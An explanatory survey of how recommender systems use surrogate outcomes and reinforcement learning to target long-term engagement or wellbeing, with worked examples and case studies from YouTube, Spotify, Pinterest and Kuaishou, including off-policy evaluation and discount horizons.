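### People who leave the data

Short experiments contain too many heavy users, as Sigerson and colleagues point out, and can miss people who do not open the app during the test. Those people may respond differently to the change. Someone who uses the app every few weeks, for instance, may not appear in a seven-day test of a new feed but will get it after launch.

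Wellbeing surveys have a further problem, because how people feel may affect whether they answer. Suppose that the new feed lowers wellbeing by 0.40 SD for 5 per cent of users, who then ignore the survey, and raises it by 0.01 SD for everyone else. If all of them felt equally well beforehand, the true average effect is:

0.05 × (−0.40) + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ −0.01 SD

The people who answer the survey show a gain of 0.01 SD. This could happen even if response rates were similar in the two groups, since 5 per cent of people on the old feed might ignore it because they are bored with the app.

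Without an assumption about the people who do not answer, the effect can be estimated only very roughly. If a fifth of each group is missing and the highest and lowest possible scores are five SDs apart, the missing answers alone leave a range of possible effects two SDs wide. Missing answers in the historical data can also distort the index. If the unhappiest of the heaviest late-night users never answer, the estimated harm of late-night use will be too small.

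Automatic logs do not require users to answer questions, but a surrogate based on them can count a departure as an improvement. A user who watched for 40 minutes a night and then deletes the app has no late-night use, so the historical coefficient implies a gain of 0.40 SD. That person may sleep better, but they may also have left because the feed made them miserable, or have moved to a competitor. The app's logs do not show which of these happened.

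### Narrow intervals around wrong answers

Suppose the video app tests its feed on 100,000 people per group and uses the corrected late-night coefficient. The index gives an estimated gain of 0.022 SD, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.019 to 0.025 if the coefficients are treated as known. The true effect, including the direct harm, is −0.008 SD. With a million people per group, the interval narrows to between 0.021 and 0.023, which makes the wrong estimate look more certain.

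Workshop participants observed that the intervals are especially narrow when the surrogates explain little of the outcome. An index that explains 1 per cent of the variation in WHO-5 scores has an SD of 0.10, so its interval is a tenth as wide as one calculated from the actual scores. An index that predicts the same wellbeing for everybody always gives an estimated effect of zero, with no apparent uncertainty.

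A proper interval also includes uncertainty about the coefficients, which Athey and colleagues' method allows for and earlier work on surrogates ignored. With 100 three-month tests, the satisfaction coefficient would have a standard error of about 0.16, which would widen the interval to between about −0.01 and 0.05 SD. The wider interval still covers only sampling error. The agitation at bedtime does not affect its width, because the calculation assumes no such effect.

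Workshop participants also warned that a precise estimate that later proves wrong can badly damage trust in the method. A team can reduce this risk by reporting how the estimate changes under a stated amount of direct harm. If the app's analysts allow for up to 0.03 SD of direct harm or benefit, the possible effects range from about −0.01 to +0.05 SD, before accounting for sampling error.

### What supports the candidate surrogates

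The evidence for early signals of wellbeing is much thinner than the evidence for early signals of employment or daily use.

**Regret and lost self-control.** Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) proposes independent surveys of regret to check whether platforms serve their users' long-term preferences. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model of regretted use, but the proposal gives no data on whether less regret now leads to better mood or sleep later. In the *Digital addiction* experiment, self-control and wellbeing improved together. That is encouraging, but the treatments reduced phone use directly, and a new ranking might change regret without changing wellbeing.

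**Failed attempts to stop.** An app could count how often people override a limit they set, or come back within minutes of closing it. These signals are easy to collect and close to what users mean by lost control. But the count also falls when people give up trying to stop, so a lower count could be a bad sign. Behaviour and feelings can also diverge, as they did in the Wellspent trial.

Every platform can measure late-night use, and it has an obvious connection to sleep. But it is the candidate surrogate most exposed to reverse causation, since poor sleep causes late-night scrolling. The student trial that tracked sleep reduced social media use at all hours, so it does not provide a separate coefficient for late-night minutes.

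**Satisfaction ratings.** Platforms have the most experience with these, but mainly as predictors of later use, as in Facebook's notification test.

None of these studies tested whether an index built from early signals correctly predicts a new feed's effect on wellbeing months later. The ranking experiment by Stray and colleagues comes closest. Its index of user experience fell by 0.038 SD, which would predict a fall of about 0.011 SD in the WHO-5 score with the invented satisfaction coefficient of 0.30. The confidence interval for the measured effect ran from −0.040 to 0.034 SD, which includes both the predicted fall and zero. The experiment would have needed more than 20 times as many answers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of 0.011 SD.

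## How reinforcement learning plans a sequence of recommendations

A surrogate index helps people judge a finished feed, whereas reinforcement learning changes how the feed chooses each item.

### The decision process

Researchers model a feed as a series of steps. At each step the system has a record of the user, recommends something and observes the response. The standard mathematical description is a Markov decision process. Zou, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, set one out for FeedRec, a recommender for endless shopping feeds:

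| Part | Meaning | In FeedRec |
|---|---|---|
| State (*s*) | What the system knows about the user | Who the user is, every item shown so far, the reaction to each and the time spent on it |
| Action (*a*) | What the system recommends | One product |
| Reward (*r*) | The number the system tries to make large | A weighted sum of clicks, scrolling and how soon the user returns |
| Transition | The chance of each possible next state (*s′*) | Depends on how the user reacts to the product |
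| Policy (π) | The chance of each recommendation in each state | Show the product with the highest estimated long-run value |
| Discount factor (γ) | How much less a later reward counts | A number between 0 and 1 |

The return part of FeedRec's reward is a constant divided by the time between visits, so coming back after one day earns twice as much as coming back after two. The system aims for the largest expected total, with each later reward shrunk by another factor of γ:

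E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] = E[Σ γᵗrₜ]

The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected total from recommending *a* in state *s* and following the policy afterwards. It obeys a rule called the Bellman equation, which breaks a long sequence into single steps:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ × Q(s′, a′)]

Here *a′* is the policy's next recommendation. For the best possible policy, *a′* is the item with the highest Q-value in the new state.

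Suppose the video app can open with a sensational clip or a documentary, a click is worth 1, and the system plans two steps ahead. People who click on the clip are disappointed and less likely to click again, while people who click on the documentary want more like it:

| First video | Click now | Next click, if they clicked | Next click, if they did not | Q-value with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
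| Clip | 30% | 10% | 20% | 0.30 + 0.9 × (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.453 |
| Documentary | 25% | 60% | 20% | 0.25 + 0.9 × (0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.20) = 0.520 |

An ordinary ranking model would show the clip. Reinforcement learning would choose the documentary with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, or any value above about 0.38.

A real system has to estimate Q-values from data. It could record everything a user does after each recommendation and average the totals, but those totals vary enormously from one user to the next. The alternative is to update the estimate after every step, using the system's own estimate for the step that follows. One such method, SARSA, works like this:

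new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α sets how far each observation moves the estimate. If the old estimate is 0.40, the user clicks, the next video's estimate is 0.50 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.45) = 0.505. A related method, Q-learning, uses the highest Q-value available in the next state instead of the one for the video the system showed.

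Building estimates on other estimates reduces noise but can compound errors. Zou and colleagues warn that the estimates may never converge when engineers combine this method with neural networks and old data. FeedRec therefore has a second network that simulates users and supplies extra training data.

### Two systems at YouTube

YouTube published two influential systems within a few months of each other. The first adjusts the policy directly, without a Q-function. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, adapted an older algorithm called REINFORCE to choose among millions of videos:

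1. A neural network condenses the user's past activity into a list of numbers, the state.
2. From the state, the policy gives every video a probability.
3. For each video that a user clicked in the past, the system adds up the rewards over the following 4 to 10 hours, with later ones discounted.
4. It makes that video more probable in that state, by an amount that depends on the total.
5. It multiplies the adjustment by π/β, where π is the new policy's probability of recommending the video and β is the probability under the older policies that produced the data.

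The last step is the off-policy correction. Without it, the algorithm becomes more likely to recommend a video simply because older systems showed it often. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with ten items worth 1 to 10 points and an old policy that favours the worst ones. By their formula, the uncorrected algorithm chooses the best item 4.5 per cent of the time, as often as the worst, while the corrected version always chooses the best.

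YouTube shows many videos at once, so a policy that puts all its probability on one video is unsuitable. A further correction multiplies each adjustment by K(1 − π)^(K−1), where π is the video's probability and K is the number of videos the policy draws. With K = 16, the multiplier is close to 16 for a video with almost no probability and 0.56 for a video with a 20 per cent probability. The policy therefore quickly raises the probability of good videos it has rarely recommended, and stops raising the probability of a likely video before little is left for the others.

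In live tests, the first correction did not significantly change watch time but increased the number of videos viewed by 0.53 per cent. Adding the second raised watch time by 0.85 per cent and reduced the number of videos viewed by 0.16 per cent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the gains cannot be added together because each improved version became the control for the next test.

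Both versions in each test used the same reward over the same few hours. The tests therefore show that correcting for old data helps, but not that planning hours ahead beats planning for the next click, although people often treat the results as evidence for long-term planning. Chen and colleagues interpreted the increase in videos viewed as a sign of greater enjoyment, although their best version slightly reduced the number viewed.

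The second system, SlateQ, does estimate Q-values. Its difficulty is that the action is a whole page of videos, which researchers call a slate. There are about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways to arrange ten videos from a shortlist of 100, far too many to try. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, get round this with two assumptions: the user picks at most one video from the page, and only that video affects the reward and the user's next state. The value of a slate is then an average over its videos:

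Q(s, slate) = Σ (chance that the user picks video *i*) × (long-run value of picking *i*)

The system needs only one long-run value per video, which it learns with SARSA. To build a page, it multiplies each video's immediate appeal by its long-run value and shows the highest-scoring videos first. A video with an appeal of 0.2 and a long-run value of 15 minutes of viewing scores 3, so it ranks above a video with an appeal of 0.4 and a long-run value of 5 minutes, which scores 2.

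Ie and colleagues tested SlateQ against YouTube's existing system on the site's home page for three weeks. Both systems had the same network structure and information about users, but the existing one scored videos by immediate engagement, so the test is better evidence for planning than the REINFORCE experiments. Users of SlateQ spent significantly more time engaged in each session.

The second assumption is reasonable for predicting viewing time, since a video that nobody opens adds none, but much less reasonable for mood. Someone may scroll past a distressing headline and still feel worse, but SlateQ would attribute none of that change to the headline. Ie and colleagues accept that items people don't open can affect them, giving curiosity as their example, but treat the effect as small.

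### What companies call reinforcement learning now

Many recent production systems use reinforcement learning methods from language model training, but plan no further ahead than an ordinary ranker. The Chinese short-video company Kuaishou replaced much of its recommendation pipeline with a single model that generates a code for each video, much as a language model generates words. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), the model handled a quarter of requests and raised time spent by 0.54 per cent on the main app and 1.24 per cent on a lighter version.

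*OneMall* (2026) gives the steps for Kuaishou's shopping service. The model proposes several items for one request, and a second model, the reward model, predicts how the user would respond to each and combines the predictions into a score. The system then calculates:

advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

If three items score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, their advantages are about −0.9, −0.5 and +1.4. Training makes the third item more likely and the other two less likely. The calculation doesn't include the next state, so, unlike in the documentary example, an item gets no credit for what follows it.

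Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues make the same criticism of OneRec and a similar system, OxygenREC, in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (2026). They argue that such training aligns the generator with the ranking model rather than increasing long-term reward.

Kuaishou's next version replaced some of the predicted responses with real ones. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward based on how long someone watched a video, compared with how long they usually watch videos of similar length. The team chose playing time partly because it closely tracks time in the app and use over seven days. The system therefore uses playing time as a surrogate for weekly use, but still does not plan a week of recommendations.

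The gains are small compared with those of the earlier systems. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports that this kind of training increased time spent by 0.23 per cent in a test of about a week. Making fuller use of very long viewing histories can increase it by as much. When Kuaishou's ranking model did this in *ECHO* (2026), time spent on the two apps rose by 0.24 and 0.37 per cent in seven days.

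Matveev and colleagues' music recommender plans over several steps to maximize the discounted total reward for a listening session. The reward is 1 for a like and up to 0.1 for playing a track, depending on how much of it the listener plays. The researchers tested the recommender only on recorded data. A few systems, including Spotify's podcast recommender, plan over weeks.

### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

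The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), which engineers call the effective horizon. With γ = 0.9, as in the music recommender, the horizon is ten steps. The first ten recommendations get 65 per cent of the total weight, and all those after the fiftieth together get about half a per cent.

Suppose someone sees 200 videos a day on the video app. An effect on their sleep 30 days from now is 6,000 steps away:

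| Discount factor | Effective horizon | In days of use | Weight of a reward 30 days away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 videos | 0.05 | 10⁻²⁷⁵ |
| 0.99 | 100 videos | 0.5 | 10⁻²⁶ |
| 0.999 | 1,000 videos | 5 | 0.002 |
| 0.99983 | 6,000 videos | 30 | 0.37 |

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a recommender plans over only a few minutes of scrolling, even if it is meant to be long-term. Adding perfect sleep data to the reward would have almost no effect on its recommendations, because a month of badly disrupted sleep would count for less than a tiny fraction of a second of watch time tonight.

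A system can plan further ahead with the same discount factor if each step covers more time. In *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Bhandari and colleagues (2023) treat each day as one step in a system for Meta's advertisements. They keep 15 days of data, which they equate to a discount factor (γ) of about 0.8. This is lower than the music recommender's, but the system plans about five days ahead. In a six-week test, purchases and other responses that advertisers wanted rose by 4 to 10 per cent. SlateQ similarly discounts by the time between visits instead of the number of recommendations.

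Setting γ to 0.99983 makes the discounted total much noisier, because it includes rewards from further in the future. If each reward varies independently with an SD of 1, the total has a variance of 1/(1 − γ²). That is about 5 with γ = 0.9 and 3,000 with γ = 0.99983, so measuring the same effect of one recommendation takes about 570 times as much data. The problem is worse in practice because rewards are not independent, since some people watch far more than others all month. In *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024) compare measuring a recommendation's long-term effect to measuring what one unhealthy meal does to a person's lifetime health.

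One common compromise is to plan within a single visit. In *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Mazoure, Mineiro and colleagues (2021) use the example of an online shop that customers may visit up to five times a month to show how this can go wrong. A system that plans each visit separately makes a sale every time, but it shows customers only what they need that day. They never discover the rest of the catalogue, so they have fewer reasons to return. The system cannot account for the lost visits because it treats the number of visits as fixed.

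Mazoure and colleagues add a bonus at the end of each visit equal to the estimated value of the customer's state when they leave. The system still plans only a few steps, but the bonus rewards it for leaving customers wanting to come back. The video app could in principle use predicted sleep as the bonus, but it would then depend on that prediction in the same way as a surrogate index does.

### Judging a new policy from old data

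A company would like to know how a policy will perform before giving it to users, but its records contain only responses to what older policies recommended. Estimating a new policy's value from such records is called off-policy evaluation. For a single recommendation, the basic method is to reweight the data:

estimated value = average of [π(a|s) / β(a|s) × r]

If the old policy showed a calm video in 10 per cent of cases and the new one would show it in 20 per cent, each recorded response to that video counts twice. For this method to work, the old policy must have shown, at least occasionally, everything the new one might show. The method also requires accurate values of β. YouTube had to estimate these because its data came from several systems, some of which Chen and colleagues did not control.

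For a sequence, the weight is the product of the ratios at every step, and here the method can break down. Suppose the app chooses between two videos each time. The old policy picks each half the time, and the new one picks the first 55 per cent of the time. The ratios are 1.1 and 0.9, which average 1, and their squares average 1.01. If the steps are independent, the average squared weight after *T* steps is 1.01ᵀ. It tells the company roughly how many times more data it needs than if it had simply tried the new policy:

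| Period | Steps | Extra data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten videos | 10 | 1.1 times |
| One day | 200 | 7 times |
| One week | 1,400 | 1 million times |
| 30 days | 6,000 | 10²⁶ times |

After 30 days, a typical user's history has a weight of about 10⁻¹³. The weights still average 1, so the estimate depends almost entirely on histories so rare that the records probably contain none.

Estimating a reward on the first day requires only that day's weights, so the same records might predict tomorrow's viewing quite well, but estimating a WHO-5 wellbeing score on day 30 requires all 6,000 weights. The amount of data needed also depends on how different the policies are. If the new policy picked the first video 50.5 per cent of the time, the average squared ratio would be 1.0001 and the company would need less than twice as much data for the whole month. The company can therefore use old data to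 evaluate a month under a policy almost identical to the current one, but such a small change is unlikely to have a detectable effect on anybody's sleep.

### Avoiding the product of weights

The YouTube team kept the weight for the current recommendation, capped at about 20, and dropped the weights for all later ones. When they raised the cap to about 150, watch time fell by 0.52 per cent, probably because a few lucky recommendations had too much influence. Dropping the later weights introduces only a small error if the new policy stays close to the old one. But it in effect assumes that the rest of the feed does not change, which is a poor assumption if harm comes from a month of slightly different videos. Matveev and colleagues keep several of the later weights, and estimate that this gives a better policy than keeping only one weight.

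Another option is to predict what users would have done. Analysts fit a model of rewards, and perhaps of how users change, and run the new policy on it. This is far less noisy, but the model may be badly wrong in situations that the old policy rarely produced. A doubly robust estimator combines prediction with weighting. For one recommendation:

estimated value = average of [predicted reward under the new policy + weight × (actual reward − predicted reward)]

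The result is correct on average if either the predictions or the weights are right. But over many steps, the product of weights still multiplies the prediction errors. Wellbeing also varies a lot for unpredictable reasons. Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024) show in *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* that this kind of variation in a late outcome keeps the estimate noisy even for a single decision.

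Saito and colleagues reduce the noise by reweighting early responses instead of recommendations. Suppose that 10 per cent of people spend 40 minutes on the app late at night under the old policy, and 12 per cent do under the new one. People with that response get a weight of 1.2, whichever of the thousands of possible videos they saw. A separate model predicts any effect of the recommendations that the early responses do not capture, so the method can still work when surrogacy partly fails, provided that this model is accurate enough. On data from a music streaming service, the method estimated long-term results more accurately than the other methods that did not require a long experiment.

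*Off-policy Policy Gradient With State Distribution Correction* (Liu, Swaminathan and Agarwal, 2019) weights data from each state by how often users would reach that state under the new policy relative to the old one. If 2 per cent of recommendations reach someone who is still watching at 1 a.m. under the old policy, and 3 per cent would under the new one, data from that state gets a weight of 1.5. The method then multiplies this weight by a second ratio, the new policy's probability of making the current recommendation divided by the old policy's. It therefore needs only two ratios instead of a product of thousands.

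SARSA needs no importance weights, because it estimates the value of the policy that produced the data. Engineers then shift the recommendations slightly towards higher Q-values, collect new data and repeat. Meta's advertising system works this way and limits the Q-value's share of each score to 8 per cent.

### What the recorded state leaves out

SARSA and the state-reweighting method avoid long products by treating everyone in the same recorded state as interchangeable, however they got there. That is valid only if the state has the Markov property:

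P(next state | current state and action) = P(next state | all states and actions so far)

Maystre and colleagues point out that this is similar to the surrogacy assumption. Here the recorded state, rather than a few early measurements, must at every step capture the whole effect of everything the user has seen.

OneRec, a modern recommender system from Kuaishou, can use a history of up to 100,000 videos, about 500 days' worth at 200 a day, including how long the person watched each one and whether they liked, shared or disliked it. To make this history manageable, the system groups similar videos and averages their viewing times. It keeps exact times only for the latest 20 videos and the 256 that the person engaged with most, so a habit of watching at 1 a.m. two months ago could easily be lost in the averages. The OneRec report lists age and gender among the inputs, but nothing about mood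 or sleep.

Ie and colleagues argue that the information in an existing recommender is usually sufficient, because engineers have spent years finding whatever predicts clicks and viewing time. This is a good argument when the reward is engagement, but not when it is sleep, which those engineers were not trying to predict.

Suppose the video app's state is only the last 20 videos, and its reward is how well people say they slept, out of 10. An agitating video at 11 p.m. leads to an average rating of 6, and a calm one leads to 7. Twenty videos later, neither video is in the state, so SARSA gives both groups of users the same value, which is 6.5 if the groups are equally large. It passes that value back, step by step, to the original choice, so the two videos end up with equal Q-values even with more data.

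Unmeasured differences between people cause a second error. Suppose 80 per cent of those still watching at 1 a.m. under the old feed are insomniacs, who will rate their sleep 4, while the rest will rate it 7, so the average is 4.6. A new feed keeps more good sleepers up, so that 40 per cent of the 1 a.m. viewers are insomniacs and the average is 5.8. The value estimated for that state from the old data is still 4.6, because the record does not distinguish the two kinds of people.

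Weighting whole histories avoids both errors if the company knows the exact probability of each recommendation under the old policy, because it links each person's recommendations directly to their later answer. But over a month, this method needs more data than a company could collect. The methods that need less data depend on the state being complete.

Engineers can partly check whether the state is complete. If adding last month's videos to the current state improves a prediction of what someone will do next, the state is missing something. Engineers can run the same check for sleep only if the app has asked some users how they slept.

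## How platforms learn from outcomes that take weeks

Judging a policy over several weeks takes either an impossible amount of data or a record of everything relevant about each user. Spotify, Pinterest and Kuaishou still run recommenders designed around slow outcomes by using narrower targets. Spotify predicts how often someone will return to a particular podcast. Pinterest rewards behaviour that tends to come before more frequent use, and Kuaishou rewards a quick return to the app. These targets all measure use rather than wellbeing.

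### Spotify: what one podcast leads to

People often don't keep listening to the podcasts they are most likely to try. Spotify's older system recommended the show a user was most likely to play straight away. Maystre and colleagues instead based recommendations on an estimate of the listening that would follow over two months. They treated each day as one time step and changed one part of the app at a time, such as the banner near the top of the home screen, while the rest of the app made recommendations as before.

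They assume that recommendations matter in the long run mainly because they help people form a habit with a particular show. Their Q-function therefore counts only the days on which the user listens to the recommended show:

value of a recommendation = (chance of a listen today with it − chance without it) × (expected listening days after a listen today − expected listening days after no listen)

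Both day counts include today. To forecast them, the system keeps several running averages of whether the user listened to each show each day. Past listens fade quickly from some averages and slowly from others. A listen today raises them all, and a "stickiness" model uses the updated averages and a summary of the user's tastes to predict how many future days the user will listen.

The subtractions matter most for shows the user already knows. Suppose a regular listener to a news podcast has an 80 per cent chance of playing it today with a recommendation and 78 per cent without, and that a listen today adds 1.5 days in total. Recommending it is worth 0.02 × 1.5 = 0.03 days. For a half-forgotten show, the chances might be 20 per cent with a recommendation and 5 per cent without, and a listen might add 4 days, so recommending it is worth 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 days. When Maystre and colleagues analysed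 past data on three podcasts, they found that the largest gains often came from users who had been listening less.

For a show the user has never heard, the chance of a listen without the recommendation is close to zero. Spotify checked this by choosing shows for some users and then not displaying them. Those users were about a tenth as likely to discover the show as users who saw the recommendation. The formula then shrinks to:

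score = chance of a listen now × (1 + expected return days over the next 59 days)

With two invented shows:

| Show | Chance of a listen | Expected return days | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity interviews | 10% | 2 | 0.30 |
| History series | 6% | 9 | 0.60 |

The older system would recommend the interviews and the new one the history series.

Spotify learns the return days from everyone who discovered a show at least 60 days earlier, including people who found it through search. Pooling the data is valid only if people who find a show through the banner later listen to it as much as similar people who find it another way. The formula also leaves out any effect that recommending one show has on listening to others. Maystre and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, because a successful recommendation may replace other listening and a poor one may make the user close the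 app.

The team first tested the system on the home banner in 12 countries or regions. Each user got one recommendation during a week, and the team followed their listening for 60 days. Fewer people tried the recommended show than under the older system, but the average time spent on it rose by 81 per cent and the number of days by 32 per cent. Median listening time rose by more than 80 per cent, so a few devoted fans do not explain the result. The forecasts closely matched how often people came back, which supports pooling the data.

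The 81 per cent gain covers only time spent on the recommended show, and only the 63 per cent of users for whom the test's four methods did not all pick the same show. If the other users listened about as much, the gain across all users would be about 51 per cent. Some of the extra minutes may also have replaced time spent on other podcasts.

A second test measured all podcast listening, wherever in the app it started. For nine weeks, Spotify used the new scores to order a row of suggested shows on the home screen. The effect took many weeks to build up. By week eight, users spent 1.7 per cent more time listening to podcasts than the control group. This figure is a better guide to the system's overall effect than the 81 per cent, and it is still large for a change to one row.

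### Forecasting day 60 on day ten

Return days take two months to count, so the first system could not judge newly released shows and gave them all the same default forecast. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald et al., 2025) uses the data that arrive during those two months.

Each listener's history with a show is a list of 60 daily entries recording whether they listened. From older shows, the team estimates the average for each day, how much shows differ, and how strongly early listening correlates with later listening. These estimates provide a starting forecast for a new show and the uncertainty in that forecast. A Bayesian filter updates both every day by combining the forecast with new evidence, weighting each by its reliability.

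Suppose that new shows average 6 return days, with an SD of 3 between shows, and that a show's true popularity in its first ten days has a correlation of 0.8 with its 60-day result. A new show then does 1 SD better than average in its first ten days:

| Evidence | Forecast of return days | SD of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Ten days, few listeners | 7.2 | 2.5 |
| Ten days, very many listeners | 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 8.4 | 3 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 1.8 |

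In the middle row, chance differences between listeners are as large as the real differences between shows, so the forecast moves only half as far.

A system that always picked the show with the highest forecast might never learn that a neglected show was good. In theory and in simulations, Zhang and colleagues avoid this with Thompson sampling. For each recommendation, the system draws a random number from every show's range of plausible values and picks the show with the highest draw. An untested show with a forecast of 6 return days and an SD of 3 would be picked about a quarter of the time over an established show known to bring 8. If the untested show's first ten days went 1 SD worse than average and it had very many listeners, its forecast would drop to 3.6 with an SD of 1.8, and the system would pick it less than 1% of the time.

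The team also proves an upper limit on the average listening the system loses by not always recommending the best show. Using early data multiplies the main part of this limit by exp(−V), where *V* is the amount of information that incomplete histories add about a show's true value. Before any show has completed its 60 days, this factor equals the SD of the forecast with the early data divided by the SD without them. In the example it is 1.8 ÷ 3 = 0.6, so the main part of the limit falls by 40 per cent.

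In simulations based on real listening data from 200 shows, the filter did almost as well as a hypothetical system that could see all 60 days of results immediately. A system that rewarded only whether listeners came back on the second day kept choosing worse shows. But when the filter had not first learned from older shows, it did about as badly as a system that waited 60 days for each result.

The live test involved hundreds of millions of users over two months, but it did not use Thompson sampling. Spotify ranked shows by their average forecast and did not explore on purpose, so the results are evidence for the filter alone. The control group had the stickiness system from the earlier tests. The table gives changes per recommendation displayed:

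| | Recently released shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| Users trying the show | almost +30% | slightly fewer |
| Days of listening over 60 days | over +50% | +7% |
| Minutes of listening over 60 days | over +50% | over +10% |

The two groups saw similar numbers of recommendations, so the gains came from better recommendations. These measures count only listening that began with a click on a recommendation, so they do not show whether people listened more in total.

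### Pinterest: looking for early signs of a lasting return

Other platforms put surrogates directly into the reward. An early example is *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (2022), in which Wang, Sharma and colleagues at Google looked for behaviour that predicted whether users would return to a large video service, evidently YouTube. They chose five measures: diversity of viewing, repeated viewing, high-quality viewing, persistent interest in a topic, and return visits to particular pages. They added these to a reinforcement learning system's reward, and live experiments showed improvements in long-term user experience, by which they meant return visits.

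Pinterest is a service for finding and saving images. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) argue that measures used for video do not work well on Pinterest, because saving or downloading an image reveals more about a user's interest than looking at it for a long time. They searched for new signals among people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4 per cent of these people then used it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The team used about 1,000 measures of one day's behaviour to train a model to predict which people would do so.

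The model was moderately accurate. Given one person who became active and one who did not, it would rank them correctly 65 to 70 per cent of the time. Its main use was to show which behaviours carried the information, and the answer depended on whether the team allowed for how much each person had seen. Suppose someone usually clicks on 10 of the 100 Pins they see in a day, and today clicks on 18 out of 300. Their clicks have gone up, but their click rate has fallen from 10 to 6 per cent. Several signals changed sign with this adjustment:

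| Behaviour | Link with later activity, before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring related Pins | Positive | Positive |
| Saving Pins | Positive | Positive |
| Engaging deeply with varied subjects | Positive | Positive |
| Clicking on Pins | Positive | Negative |
| Engaging lightly with varied subjects | Positive | Negative |

A system that rewarded raw clicks would therefore encourage browsing associated with less activity later. The adjustment removes one source of error, but it does not show that the remaining signals cause people to return. For example, somebody who has just decided to redo their kitchen will save many Pins and come back often, whatever Pinterest recommends.

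People who open and save a Pin on the home feed go on to view 7.8 more screens of content on average, compared with 4.45 for people who are just on that feed. People whose visits last more than five minutes also come back about 2.2 hours sooner than people with shorter visits. Wang and colleagues at Pinterest infer that deeper actions lead to longer sessions, which lead to quicker return and then better retention, but they acknowledge that the evidence is observational. In *Save, Revisit, Retain*, Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier Pinterest project that linked each save to later visits to the saved Pin. They note that a notification or a change in what the user wants could equally explain a visit.

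The team turned its findings into three rewards. The first adds up saves, downloads and screenshots later in the same visit, giving less weight to later ones. The second is a penalty for Pins that people open and abandon within about a second without doing anything useful afterwards. The third favours Pins that engage people in something unlike their established interests. Pinterest uses these rewards without long-horizon planning. An ordinary ranking model predicts each of the first two and adds it to the score with a weight. For the third, Pinterest gives such Pins double weight in training.

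Pinterest tested each reward on the home feed for three to four weeks or so. A "successful" session is a visit with at least one action such as a save or a search:

| Reward | Successful sessions | Total time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions | +0.36% | +0.10% |
| Penalty for abandoned Pins | +0.16% | +0.35% |
| New interests | +0.10% | +0.15% |

The first reward also raised the number of weekly users by 0.1 per cent. The first version of the penalty counted a Pin as abandoned if anybody left it within one second. Overall results on the home feed improved, but because Pinterest kept measuring retention separately for different kinds of users over a longer period, it found that less frequent users were becoming less active. Even a half-second look often led these users to something useful, so the penalty was removing Pins they wanted. Halving the threshold for them solved the problem.

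### Kuaishou: making the time to return the reward

Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, come closest to rewarding retention itself. Other models at Kuaishou already predict eight responses to each video, including watch time, likes and comments. The paper's system chooses the eight weights for combining these predictions into a score, which is a much smaller problem than choosing directly among millions of videos. It resets the weights each time the app requests videos, using the person's profile, past behaviour and last three requests. The app then shows the six videos with the highest scores.

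The system tries to make the gaps between visits as short as possible. If *T₁* is the time from the end of this visit to the start of the next, *T₂* the gap after that, and so on, it minimises the expected value of:

T₁ + 0.95T₂ + 0.95²T₃ + …

The discount applies only between visits, so every request in a visit gets equal credit for a quick return. The effective horizon is therefore 20 visits, whereas applying the same discount factor to every video would shorten it to 20 videos.

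Return times are noisy, because holidays, news and work affect them more than any recommendation does. Cai and colleagues divide each gap between visits by a rough prediction of it. If the predicted gap is five hours and the person returns after four, the ratio is 0.8. If the predicted gap is one hour, the same four-hour absence would give a ratio of 4, but the system caps the ratio at 3. Kuaishou also trains separate policies for very active and less active users, since otherwise the very active ones would dominate the training.

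Returns are also too rare to guide learning on their own, so the system has a second Q-function for watch time and interactions, with a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations. Cai and colleagues justify this by noting that people who engage more tend to return sooner. The system therefore still relies on watch time as a surrogate, even though it was built to reward retention directly.

The best evidence that planning over several visits helps comes from a simulation. The average gap between visits was 2.001 days with a basic version that considered only the next return, 1.961 days with one that also planned over later visits, and 1.892 days with the full system. The live test compared the system with an automated search for good ranking weights, so it does not isolate the benefit of planning. After about 100 days, people opened the app 0.45 per cent more often and there were 0.2 per cent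 more daily users. Next-day retention rose by 0.053 per cent and seventh-day retention by 0.063 per cent.

Gains of this size are typical for a mature app. *ConAlign* (2026), which describes another Kuaishou system, calls retention "notoriously difficult to improve at scale" and reports a 0.069 per cent increase in daily users. *SWIM* (2026) reports that a better way of choosing between whole lists of videos raised a seven-day retention measure by 0.048 per cent. Kuaishou has 400 million daily users, so a 0.2 per cent gain is 800,000 people, and small gains can justify a lot of engineering work.

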